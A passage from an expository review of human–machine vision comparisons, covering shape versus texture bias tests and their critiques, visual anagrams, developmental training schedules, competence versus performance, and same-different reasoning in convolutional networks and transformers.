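They also built figures in which nearby and distant information conflict. In a cross with one arm hidden, continuing the nearest edges gives a straight side, while completing the symmetry gives a fourth arm. Both answers fit the visible pixels. The natural copy's drawing was closer to the symmetrical answer, with a mean squared error of 0.073 against 0.269 for the straight side. The texform copy's drawing was much closer to the straight side, with an error of 0.007 against 0.247 for the arm. For a circle with lobes, the natural copy's drawing was almost equally close to both answers, while the texform copy's again continued the nearby edges.

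This is good evidence that coherent objects in the training images help maintain completion based on the whole figure. It does not show how the tendency first arose, because both copies started from a model that already favoured the fourth arm.

To find the parts responsible, Li and colleagues ranked the 128 attention heads in the half of the natural copy that draws the picture. For broken lines, they ranked the heads by swapping each head's activity between aligned and disrupted figures. On 40 new figures, removing the 32 top-ranked heads raised the reconstruction error from 0.056 to 0.081, almost the same as for disrupted figures with all heads working. These heads clearly matter for drawing the line, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that removing a quarter of the heads may also impair drawing in general. They report no comparison with randomly removed heads for the broken lines. In their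 comparison for the Kanizsa squares, the top-ranked heads generally mattered more than random ones, but they ranked and tested the heads on the same figures.

None of the 16 heads that mattered most for the broken lines were among the 16 that mattered most for placing the Kanizsa edges correctly. The model may therefore complete the two kinds of figure by different mechanisms, but the tasks also differed in what was hidden and how the researchers scored the drawings. Even for the same Kanizsa figures, the ranking of heads changed considerably when the researchers scored the strength of the edges instead of their position.

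## What does a preference for shape or texture say about how a network recognises objects?

Gestalt figures do not look much like the photographs a classifier learns from, so its responses to them may reveal little about how it recognises a cat. The best-known comparison of classifiers with human vision uses everyday objects instead. Each image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, and the experimenter records which of the two the person or classifier names.

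### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tried to decide between two accounts of how convolutional networks recognise objects. The first is that the networks combine edges into larger and larger parts until they have the shape of the whole object. The second is that texture matters more than overall shape. BagNet's good results with small image patches had made this second account plausible.

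Networks recognised black silhouettes and line drawings, which contain little or no texture, much less well than people did. But the networks had never seen such pictures in training, so unfamiliarity could explain their poorer performance. Geirhos and colleagues therefore looked for images that resemble natural ones but whose shape and texture indicate different objects.

They made them by style transfer, which uses a trained convolutional network to combine two pictures. A program adjusts the pixels of a new image until the network's activity at each position resembles its activity for the first picture. At the same time, it matches a summary of the activity for the second picture. For each pair of filters *i* and *j*, the summary is

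*G*(*i*, *j*) = Σₚ *F*ᵢ(*p*) · *F*ⱼ(*p*),

where *F*ᵢ(*p*) is the activity of filter *i* at position *p*. Because the sum runs over all positions, it records which features occur together but not where they are. The result might be a cat's outline covered in elephant skin.

The sources were 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures from 16 categories. For objects without a characteristic surface, the texture was a crowd of them, such as many bottles side by side. All four networks in the study had classified every source picture correctly. The team made 1,280 images and analysed the 1,200 in which shape and texture disagreed. Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons. If *n*ₛ answers match the shape and *n*ₜ match the texture, then

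shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ).

Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks use fundamentally different strategies. They then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that repaints each photograph in the style of a random painting so that texture no longer predicts the category. This network's shape bias was 81%, which shows that the preference for texture comes from the training images, not the network's design.

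### Preference, dependence and information

Calling a network biased towards texture can mean that it classifies images by texture when shape and texture conflict, that it needs texture to recognise ordinary photographs, or that it contains little information about shape. The cue-conflict test measures only the first of these.

Suppose a network gives each category one point if its shape matches the image and two if its texture matches, then picks the category with the most points. It labels a cat with elephant skin an elephant, and because texture wins every such conflict, its shape bias is zero. Yet it can still recognise the object in an ordinary photograph when either cue is removed. For a photograph of a cat, the cat category gets three points with both cues, two without shape and one without texture, which is still more than any other category gets. If shape earned no points, the early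 layers might still detect it, but the last step would not use it.

There is evidence that real networks can hold information about shape that they do not fully use when classifying images. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that one can extract more information about shape from a network's later layers than its answers reflect. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cite a 2021 study by Islam and colleagues for a similar point, that deeper layers contain shape features that do not consistently affect classification.

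Convolutional networks can also learn to use shape. Hermann's team trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

One reason networks don't learn to favour shape from ImageNet is that training usually involves cutting a random piece out of each photograph and enlarging it. The piece can be as small as 8% of the picture, so it may show fur but no outline. When Hermann and colleagues used the centre of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. With large random crops, distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training, it reached 62.2%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

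### Problems with the score

Shape bias excludes every image that the network assigns to neither the shape category nor the texture category. Hermann's standard ResNet-50 assigned 11.7% of the images to the shape category and 48.4% to the texture category, so its shape bias of 19.5% excludes the other 40%.

The score also rises if a network gets worse at naming texture, even if it gets no better at naming shape. Applying an edge filter to half of the training images raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 24.8%. Shape answers increased only from 11.7% to 12.8%, while texture answers fell from 48.4% to 38.9%. The drop in texture answers alone would have raised the score to 23.1%, which is about two-thirds of the way to 24.8% from where it started. In the network with a shape bias of 62.2%, by contrast, shape answers more than tripled to 38.3%, so that network had become much better at naming shape.

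*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses two hypothetical networks to show that shape bias doesn't measure how often a network recognises either the shape or the texture. One network names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, while the other names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, because the measure is the share of shape answers among only those answers that match the shape or the texture. The paper also reports that storing a network's numbers less and less precisely raised its shape bias while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell.

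Measured shape bias also depends on which answers a network is allowed to give. Geirhos and colleagues sorted ImageNet's thousand categories into 16, and a network's answer had to be one of these. If its best guess is "rabbit", which is not among the 16, and its next is "cat", the test records "cat". Across the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested, this restriction raised average accuracy from 4% to 20% for shape and from 21% to 30% for texture. Shape bias calculated from these averages would rise from 16% to 40%. The restricted score is fairer for comparing networks with the people in the 2018 experiment, because they also had only 16 options.

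### Problems with the images

Geirhos and colleagues themselves noted that many of the images seemed hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues showed cue-conflict images to 88 people and asked them to name the shape in some and the texture in others. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if people agree no more than by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

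The human score of 95.9% may therefore not reflect a general preference for shape, because people who can't tell what the texture is will name the shape whether or not they prefer it. In a control experiment in 2018, people told to name the texture still gave many shape answers. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign of how strong the preference is, but it would also happen if people could not recognise the textures. People had identified almost all the original texture pictures, so style transfer probably made the textures harder to recognise. The networks still named the texture far more often than the shape, so people and networks do differ on these images, but the difference may lie partly in which cues they can recognise.

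Burgert and colleagues raise three further objections. The texture in these images comes with colours and pieces of outline, so a texture answer may not be a response to texture alone. The texture also fills the background, so it takes up more space than the shape. And the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

Direct evidence supports the objection about the background. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture outside the object and tested 86 networks. Shape bias rose consistently, by about as much as it does with training on stylised images, although the networks had not changed. The objection about icons is plausible but untested. Burgert's own experiment used written labels but no conflicting cues.

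Kim and colleagues replaced the conflict images with two separate sets. One shows only shape, for ten categories with distinctive shapes such as hourglasses, and the other shows only texture, for ten categories with distinctive surfaces such as strawberries. For each set they calculate

sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1/*r*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number of images and *r*ᵢ is the rank of the right category among all the network's categories for image *i*. A right category in second place counts ½, and one in hundredth place 1/100. Separate scores for the two cues solve the ratio problem, and people agreed much better about these images, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

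Kim and colleagues' new test meets their other standards less well. They require shape and texture cues to be equally informative, but convolutional networks named the right category for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. The two sets also show different objects, so a gap between the scores may only mean that strawberries are easier to recognise than hourglasses. Kim and colleagues calculate a preference from the two scores, but no image contains conflicting cues, so the test can't show which cue a network would follow if the two conflicted. They validated the benchmark partly by checking whether different kinds of training changed the results in the direction they expected. This check favours a test whose results match their expectations, even where those expectations may be wrong.

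### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much people and networks depend on shape, texture and colour, instead of which they prefer. They took 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time. Cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its global shape, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. A filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges weakens texture, and turning the picture grey removes colour. Twenty people took part, and each saw one version of each picture for 200 milliseconds. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and networks kept.

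| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (vision transformer trained on images with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

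Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. The two ResNet-50s have the same design, so how much they depend on local shape must vary with training. CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

These results don't contradict those of 2018, since the points network from the example above would follow texture in every conflict but lose no accuracy when texture was removed. But the ranking of the cues is less certain than it appears in the table, because the manipulations differed in strength. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left 18% of the original value on Burgert's measure of shape, while the smoothing filter left 52% on the measure of texture. A network that depended equally on both cues would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffling.

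Shuffling also affects more than shape. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each of the 36 pieces is about 37 pixels across. BagNet-33's largest window, 33 pixels across, fits inside a single piece at only about 2% of positions and otherwise contains a seam between unrelated pieces. Even a network that only collected evidence from small patches might therefore do badly. The 28% shows that the basic ResNet-50 handles these pictures poorly, but not that it normally relies on the outlines of parts.

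The shuffled pictures may be as unfamiliar to a network as the line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues found unsuitable. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling adds edges where the blocks meet, and that some modern training methods alter images in similar ways. The improvement from 28% to 62% with modern training may therefore be partly due to training on similarly altered pictures.

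They also chose most of the photographs by how confidently a ResNet-50 classified them, which may have favoured pictures rich in the cues that network uses. They counted a network's answer only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. When they accepted the highest-scoring category instead, the basic ResNet-50's result for local shape rose from 28% to 36%, but the order of the cues stayed the same.

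### Matching the damage

When suppressing a cue causes a large drop in accuracy, the network may depend heavily on that cue, or the manipulation may have removed a lot of information about the category. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (July 2026), Jiang, Luo and colleagues tried to compare manipulations that remove the same amount of this information.

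They describe each picture by the strength of its detail at several scales in 21 regions, without using a neural network. From the undamaged pictures they find the combinations of these features that best separate the 16 categories. They then calculate

*J* = spread between categories / spread within categories

for the undamaged and the damaged pictures. Their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is

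SDI = 1 − *J*(damaged) / *J*(undamaged).

If *J* falls from 4 to 3, for instance, the SDI is 0.25. At comparable SDI values, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy when Jiang's team blurred the pictures than when it warped them. The team concludes that these networks depend more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

But they had also changed the manipulations, using a general blur in place of the edge-preserving filter and smooth warping in place of shuffled pieces. Before any matching, four of the five networks did worse with blur than with warping at one representative setting of each. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy with blur and 72% with warping. So the new manipulations may account for much of the reversal, and matching by SDI for little of it. Calculating the SDI of Burgert's shuffled and filtered pictures would show how much the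 matching contributes.

The blur does not isolate texture either. In Jiang's checks, it cut the two texture measures to 39% and 30% of their original values, but it also cut one of the two shape measures to 57%. Blurring removes some local outlines, so the drop in accuracy may reflect dependence on those outlines.

SDI also needs checking. Jiang and colleagues fitted it to the same 800 pictures they later damaged, using up to 512 combined features. With so many features and so few pictures, a program can separate the categories partly by chance details of individual pictures. Any manipulation would disturb those details, whether or not it removed useful information. Jiang's team criticised the earlier shape measures because shifting a picture by five pixels sharply lowers the scores without changing what the picture shows, and the same shift would be a good test of SDI.

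Jiang and colleagues say that their conclusion depends on the manipulations, networks and features they chose. Together, the two suppression studies support the claim that how much a convolutional network appears to depend on shape or texture varies with how the experimenter removes them. This claim is narrower than the studies' titles and abstracts suggest.

### The same pieces in a different order

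Shape can mean the curve of an ear or the arrangement of a whole animal, and shape bias does not distinguish between them. Geirhos and colleagues argued that the images in Stylized-ImageNet force a network to combine information over long distances. But when they trained BagNet-33 on these images, its top five answers still included the right category for 48.9% of new stylised images, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50. Stylising an image evidently leaves many small pieces of outline that a network can use.

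Doshi and colleagues designed a test that a network should not be able to solve by recognising small pieces of an image alone. Their visual anagrams are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. To make a pair, an image generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, it calculates one correction that makes the picture more like a wolf and another that makes the rearranged picture more like an elephant. It then puts the pieces of the second correction back in the original order and adds the two corrections together.

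The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network names both pictures correctly. There are nine categories, so random guessing would succeed on about 1 pair in 81. A network that ignored the arrangement would give both pictures the same answer and never get a pair right.

Scores varied widely among the 86 networks. ResNet-50 got 12 of the 72 pairs right. A vision transformer trained on labelled images got 17. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images paired with text, got 56, although the two transformers have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. The best networks approached the human score.

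Three methods greatly increased shape bias but barely changed the configural score: training on stylised images, adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, and keeping only the most active units in each layer. For a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, maps of influential pixels often highlighted small fragments rather than the whole object. Shape bias and the configural score correlate across all the networks (*r* = 0.64), but a high shape bias is not enough to show that a network uses the whole arrangement.

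Doshi and colleagues considered whether networks could solve anagrams using the new patterns that form where two pieces meet. Three BagNets got only one, two and four pairs right, so small cues at the seams are an unlikely explanation. But the pieces are 64 pixels wide, and even BagNet-33 can only use cues up to 33 pixels wide. As with the closed outlines, this control therefore can't rule out a larger cue, such as one covering parts of two neighbouring pieces.

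The anagrams share some of the weaknesses that critics see in the cue-conflict test. Networks must choose among nine categories, and people among nine icons. The score also depends both on using arrangement and on recognising this kind of picture. The anagrams imitate black paint on a grey background, unlike most ImageNet photographs, and some of the best networks learned from much larger and more varied collections. Testing every network on ordinary pictures in the same style that need not work in a second arrangement would show how much of the difference between networks comes from familiarity with the style.

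Doshi and colleagues also intervened inside DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels that got 44 pairs right. It divides each picture into 256 patches. When they let patches in one of the middle layers draw information only from neighbours up to two steps away, the score fell sharply. When they blocked those neighbours and allowed information from all patches further away, the score hardly changed. They infer that DINOv2 needs long-range interactions to solve anagrams.

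The two interventions give more direct evidence than a score, but they differ greatly in size. A patch has at most 13 patches within two steps, counting itself, so keeping only those removes about 95% of the available patches, while blocking them removes about 5%. When only nearby patches are kept, the score might fall because each patch has too few sources, not because they are too near. Restricting each patch to 13 patches chosen at random from the whole picture would separate the two explanations.

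### A simulated infancy

People come to rely on shape without training on stylised paintings. Newborns see blurred images with little contrast and weak colour, and their vision sharpens over years. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) combines published measurements of this development into a training schedule for networks. Early in training, a program blurs the images, weakens their colours and removes low-contrast detail. It then gradually relaxes these limits until the images match what a 25-year-old would see. The researchers tested all networks on sharp images.

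They trained ResNet-50s on 1.5 million images from 565 categories and compared different strengths of the schedule with ordinary training.

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.34 | 63.0% |
| Schedule that favours accuracy | 0.70 | 65.0% |
| Balanced schedule | 0.83 | about 4 points below ordinary training |
| Schedule that favours shape | 0.90 | Lower still |

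A shape bias of 0.90 is within the human range. Contrast made the most difference. A network with only the contrast limits scored 0.73, while one with only the blur scored 0.41. Shuffling the stages produced fewer shape answers and more texture answers than keeping them in their natural order.

The higher shape bias could mean only that the networks use texture less. Lu and colleagues report that the share of shape answers grew during training, which is evidence against this. They also tested networks on pictures in which the elements of a scene form a hidden shape. Their network trained with the developmental schedule, this time on ImageNet, identified the hidden shape in 36.2% of the pictures, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on stylised images. The stylised network also has a high shape bias, so the developmental schedule seems to have an effect that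 shape bias does not measure.

A network trained on this schedule may still not recognise shape the way people do, since it missed almost two-thirds of the hidden shapes, which people find easily. Lu and colleagues describe the schedule as a simplification of infant vision, and most of their comparisons use only one trained network per condition. Visual anagrams would be a stricter test of these networks, because learning to ignore surface detail would not help them tell apart two pictures made of the same pieces.

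## Does failing a human test show that a mechanism is missing?

When a network misses a hidden shape that people find easily, it may lack the process people use, or something about the test may stop it from showing what it can do. Psychologists face the same uncertainty when an infant or an animal fails a test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers who test machines should separate competence from performance, as psychologists do.

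### What a system knows and what it shows

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence, the knowledge or ability inside a system, and performance, what the system does when prompted to use it. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed" performs badly but still knows the past tense of "swim". An English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin also performs badly, but because they lack the competence, since they don't know the language.

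Infants drop their toys, which could mean that they don't know things fall or that they control their hands poorly. So psychologists used a test that needs no hand movements. Infants watched puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air, and they looked longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them.

A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that may be because their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised in a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

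### What a fair test would equalise

Firestone describes three ways to make a comparison fairer: limit the machine as people are limited, limit people as the machine is limited, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

The first approach helps with images that contain changes too small for people to notice but large enough to mislead a network. Some of these changes don't alter what an ordinary screen displays. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues placed a model of the human retina in front of several convolutional networks and searched for changes that still misled them. To make the networks call a cat a dog, the changes had to add features that also looked doglike to people, and people who saw the picture briefly called it a dog too. The retina model may not fully explain this result, because the changes also had to mislead several networks, and Firestone notes that people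 seem more sensitive to changes that do.

The answer options can also affect whether a classifier matches people. A classifier trained on ImageNet has to choose one of its categories even for a meaningless pattern, which it may confidently label "crossword puzzle". Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone restricted people in the same way, asking them to choose between the network's label and one or more other ImageNet labels for such patterns. People chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, compares this to an inkblot that looks like a duck without anyone thinking it is one. The networks had no way to indicate whether a pattern only looked like something or actually was that thing. Still, people can agree with a network more often than chance and disagree with it on many images, so the forced choice explains only part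 of the gap.

Viewing time is harder to equalise because it has no counterpart in a standard classifier. Firestone thinks showing people an image briefly makes the comparison closer, because they have less opportunity to look again or reason about it. Funke and colleagues suggest choosing the viewing time to suit the behaviour under study, such as recognition within a certain time after the image appears.

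Another difference is that an experimenter can tell a person which line to judge, while a classifier has only its training examples to show what counts as a right answer. If it responds to a feature the experimenter did not have in mind, it may seem unaffected by an illusion when it was in effect doing a different task.

Prior experience is probably the hardest condition to match. Buckner argues that people learn from more examples than common sense suggests. At 10 to 12 images per second, roughly the rate below which people stop seeing continuous motion, an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes would see 6,000 to 7,200 images. Buckner puts the total in the tens of thousands, because even briefer exposures can have an effect and the brain replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming. Most of these images would show the same toy from slightly different angles, so they should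 count as more than one example, but they would hardly replace thousands of photographs of different toys.

### Same or different?

In 2011 François Fleuret and colleagues published the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems with simple outlined shapes. Some concern how the shapes are arranged, such as whether one lies inside another, and others concern whether two shapes are the same. People usually work out the rule from a few examples.

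These problems led Kim, Ricci and Serre to propose in 2018 that feedback was the missing mechanism. They trained nine convolutional networks with two to six layers, which did well on problems about arrangement but stayed at or near chance on problems about sameness. People needed six examples to learn one of the problems, but the best network was still not clearly above chance on it after a million. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) reports that such networks break down when the images vary too much for them to memorise.

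In a follow-up experiment, the networks had no trouble learning to judge sameness when the two objects came in separate images, according to Brown University's *Research identifies key weakness in modern computer vision systems* (2018). This suggests that they could compare objects but could not separate two objects within one image. Because the experimenters had already separated the objects, the result does not show that feedback is the only way to separate them.

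Firestone thought this failure reflected a real difference in competence, as Nim's did. Poor eyesight could not explain why people did better, people and classifiers chose between the same two answers, and the shapes did not seem to favour people. Ducklings, pigeons and insects can do similar tasks.

Funke and colleagues then took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on the same problems, using 28,000 images for each. They reported in The Gradient that its accuracy was above 90% on every problem, including those about sameness. ResNet-50 has no feedback connections, so feedback is not necessary for doing well on these images.

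The experiment changed several things at once, including the number of layers and the starting weights. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* cites work in which ResNets exceeded 99% on one SVRT sameness problem while the shallower AlexNet stayed at chance, and identifies depth as an important factor. But depth is not always enough. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023), a ResNet-50 trained from random weights on 6,400 images of similar shapes did no better than chance, while versions pretrained on ImageNet did much better.

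Networks may still differ from people in how fast they learn. With only 1,000 training images, ResNet-50 did worse on sameness than on arrangement, and Firestone called Funke and colleagues' approach inefficient brute force. Funke's team replies that people come to the test after a lifetime of seeing, and that a human visual system starting from nothing might show the same difference. The evidence from ducklings and infants weakens this reply. A duckling has had little time to practise, and Tartaglini and colleagues note that even three-month-old infants can learn to tell same from different. But evolution may have given ducklings and infants a head start that a network with random weights lacks, so learning speed depends on starting conditions as well as on the mechanism used afterwards.

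### Turning feedback into layers

There is also a mathematical reason why a test of answers cannot show that feedback is necessary. A recurrent network, in which activity feeds back into earlier calculations, computes the same function repeatedly. If *x* is the image and *h*ₜ is the activity after round *t*, then

*h*ₜ = *F*(*x*, *h*ₜ₋₁),

and the network reads its answer from *h*_T after a fixed number of rounds, *T*. One can build a network without feedback that has *T* layers, each of which computes *F*. Every layer receives the image and the previous layer's activity. The new network performs the same calculations in the same order, so it gives the same answer for every image. Researchers call this unrolling.

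Suppose the network has one unit, which starts at zero, and the rule is to halve the unit's last activity and add the input. With an input of 4, its activity is 4 after the first round, 0.5 × 4 + 4 = 6 after the second and 0.5 × 6 + 4 = 7 after the third. Three layers that each apply this rule once also produce 4, 6 and 7. If a later stage of a larger network sends signals back to an earlier one, the unrolled version sends them forward to another copy of the earlier stage.

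Unrolling a feedback network requires more units and a limit on the number of rounds, because it replaces repeated use of the same units with copies. A brain has good reason to reuse its cells, so feedback could be the efficient way to judge sameness, even though it is not the only way.

The equivalence also shows that "feedback" can mean either connections that lead back to earlier parts of a network, which ResNet-50 doesn't have, or a sequence of steps, such as selecting one shape, then the other, then comparing them. A network without backward connections could carry out that sequence across its layers. Unrolling shows that this is possible, but not that ResNet-50 learned to do it.

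Evidence about people cannot settle what networks need either. *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components in Sameness versus Spatial-Relation Visual Reasoning* compared people's electrical brain activity while they solved sameness problems and spatial-relation problems. The activity differed, which the study interprets as a sign of recurrent processes such as working memory and attention. If that interpretation is correct, the result supports the claim that people use feedback.

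### Does the ability carry over to new images?

Funke and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on new images of the kind it had trained on. Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, objected that most studies had this weakness, because someone who understands sameness can apply it to any pair of objects. Puebla and Bowers therefore tested networks on images that looked different from the training images. According to Nautilus' *Same or Different?* (2021), thickening the outlines from one pixel to two often reduced accuracy from nearly perfect to barely above chance.

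The failure persisted when Puebla and Bowers trained the networks on a wider range of images, and a network designed for judging relations had the same problem. They concluded that current deep convolutional networks could not learn same-different relations.

Tartaglini and colleagues found conditions under which the ability did carry over. They used four kinds of object: irregular outlines (squiggles), handwritten characters, shapes with colour and texture, and photographs of objects. Each image contained two objects, and "same" meant identical in every pixel. They trained networks on one kind and tested them on all four, using objects that had not appeared in training. The table gives the average accuracy on the other three kinds for networks that had first learned from captioned images through a method called CLIP. Guessing would give 50%.

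| Kind of object in training | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 83.9% | 97.8% |
| Handwritten characters | 88.9% | 82.0% |
| Coloured, textured shapes | 76.7% | 68.5% |
| Photographs | 67.6% | 72.6% |

Some of these networks also scored up to 90% on realistic images of three-dimensional objects without further training. The ResNet-50 results are evidence against the general claim that convolutional networks can't learn sameness, but they don't show that these networks would handle every change Puebla and Bowers made. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) argued that convolutional networks can learn the relation through meta-learning, which means training on many related tasks so that the network gets better at learning new ones.

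The transformer trained on photographs was right for every photograph and for 99.8% of the coloured shapes, but for only 50% of the squiggles. This failure doesn't show that it lacked "the concept of sameness", because it could evidently compare objects. It had probably learned to compare properties that squiggles don't have. Tartaglini and colleagues found that transformers usually compare colour or texture and learn to compare shape only when the training images have neither.

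Chance also affected the results. The figures in the table are averages of medians from five training runs, which differed only in their random settings. One of the five transformers trained on squiggles did much worse on unfamiliar images than the others, as did two of the five ResNet-50s trained on characters. A researcher who trained only one network might have drawn the opposite conclusion about the design.

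Success with transformers doesn't confirm the original proposal about feedback either. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* (Stabinger, Peer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the research and argued that systems for such tasks would need some form of attention. Transformers have attention heads, but these pass information only forwards, whereas Kim, Ricci and Serre had meant attention as a feedback process.

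### The smallest recognisable piece

A second apparent difference between people and machines changed when experimenters used different images. In 2016 Shimon Ullman (not the Ullman who altered the illusions) and three colleagues cropped photographs or reduced their resolution step by step until most people could no longer name the object. Recognition dropped abruptly. If 90% of people recognised one piece and only 20% recognised the next smaller one, the "recognition gap" was 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

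The average recognition gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision algorithms tested on the same pieces. Ullman's team concluded that people use features and processes that are critical for recognition and that the algorithms lack. But the search had selected pieces where people's recognition dropped sharply, and there was no reason for an algorithm's recognition to drop sharply at the same ones.

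Funke and colleagues therefore ran the search on a network, BagNet-33. They started with a photograph that it classified correctly with a probability above 0.5. At each step they made several smaller or less detailed versions and kept the one the network classified best. They stopped when the probability was below 0.5 for every new version. On Ullman's original photographs, the average gap was 0.99.

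That figure is not directly comparable with 0.14, because both the network and the pieces had changed. Testing BagNet on the pieces chosen for people would show how much of the increase came from the network. Funke and colleagues also defined the gap more strictly, subtracting the score for the best of the unrecognisable pieces, while Ullman's team had subtracted the score for the worst. The change of definition therefore cannot explain the larger gap.

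The human and network gaps are measured differently, so 0.99 doesn't mean that the network's gap is more pronounced than people's. The human figure is based on the share of people who named the object, so a large gap means that many people failed at the same step. The network's figure is based on the probability that one network assigned to the right category. A group of networks, each scored as right or wrong, would be a closer match to the group of people.

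Even so, the study removes the main reason for thinking that only people have a sharp gap. Similarly, a 2019 study by Sanjana Srivastava and colleagues found that a network had a moderately large gap on pieces chosen by a machine search, while people had a small one. By the 2016 reasoning, this would mean that people lack something critical for recognition, which is absurd.

People and networks still need different pieces. Firestone considers this difference less important, like the difference between a child who prefers stickers and an adult who prefers money. It may matter more for a claim about mechanisms, because the pieces indicate which cues each system needs. BagNet averages evidence from small patches, and there is no reason to think people do the same just because people and BagNet both have a large gap.

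### When hidden competence becomes untestable

Nobody can try every possible test, so a defender of a network could blame each failure on some undiscovered constraint. Firestone accepts that another test might still reveal an efficient grasp of sameness in the networks that failed, but he thinks far fewer likely excuses remain. Adam Santoro, a DeepMind researcher quoted in Nautilus, is more reluctant to draw conclusions from failure. He points out that neural networks can in principle approximate any function. This describes what networks could do with suitable weights, so it can't show that a particular trained network has the ability.

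The claim that a test hides a network's competence is testable if it specifies the obstacle and what would happen without it. Saying only that "something" in the test held the network back gives no such prediction. A testable version would be that the network gives higher scores to "same" pairs than to "different" pairs, but its cut-off is so high that it answers "different" every time. It would then get 50% right, and lowering the cut-off would raise its accuracy. Tartaglini and colleagues checked for this and found that it explained some, but not all, of the failures on unfamiliar images.

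Retraining is a less convincing way to reveal hidden competence. Firestone gives the example of ResNet-50 learning to favour shape after training on stylised images, and says that such networks could have used shape all along if their environment had required it. But the training changed the weights, and a person who learns Mandarin did not already know it. Retraining can refute the claim that no network of a given design could acquire an ability, but not the claim that the original network lacked it.

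Critics of networks can also make their position untestable. Buckner warns that researchers can define a competence in different ways, and that a critic can always respond to a success by demanding "real" or "genuine" learning. Puebla and Bowers avoided this by stating what a network that understands sameness should be able to do, and then testing it. Someone could now reasonably ask whether the networks recognise the same object from two angles, but failing that task would not invalidate their success with identical pictures.

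### Two opposite biases

Reading human processes into a machine's success is anthropomorphism. Funke and colleagues illustrate it with Braitenberg vehicles, machines that follow very simple rules but appear to observers to act out of fear, aggression or love. It was similarly tempting to infer human processes from success with the closed outlines.

Anthropocentrism, the opposite mistake, is crediting a system with an ability only if it does things the human way. Buckner's example is assuming that only animals that navigate by sight could have a mental map, although bats might build one from echoes. He worries most about a form he calls anthropofabulation, which also overestimates how well people do. It has led researchers to compare children sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing strangers through a plastic screen, without considering how much the children's comfort helped them.

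Buckner proposes examining human performance as sceptically as machine performance. Funke and colleagues did not fully do this in their closed-outline study, where they only assumed that people would cope with most of the variations. But exposing an unfair comparison only removes an argument against similarity. Buckner says his replies to critics are not meant to establish that networks and people think in deeply similar ways.

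Funke and colleagues offer a checklist for researchers who compare human and machine vision:

1. Isolate the property in question. People and networks differ in many ways at once, so it helps to build a network in which the property has a clear effect, as BagNet's designers did by limiting its window. Researchers should also report how far the result depends on the network's design and training.
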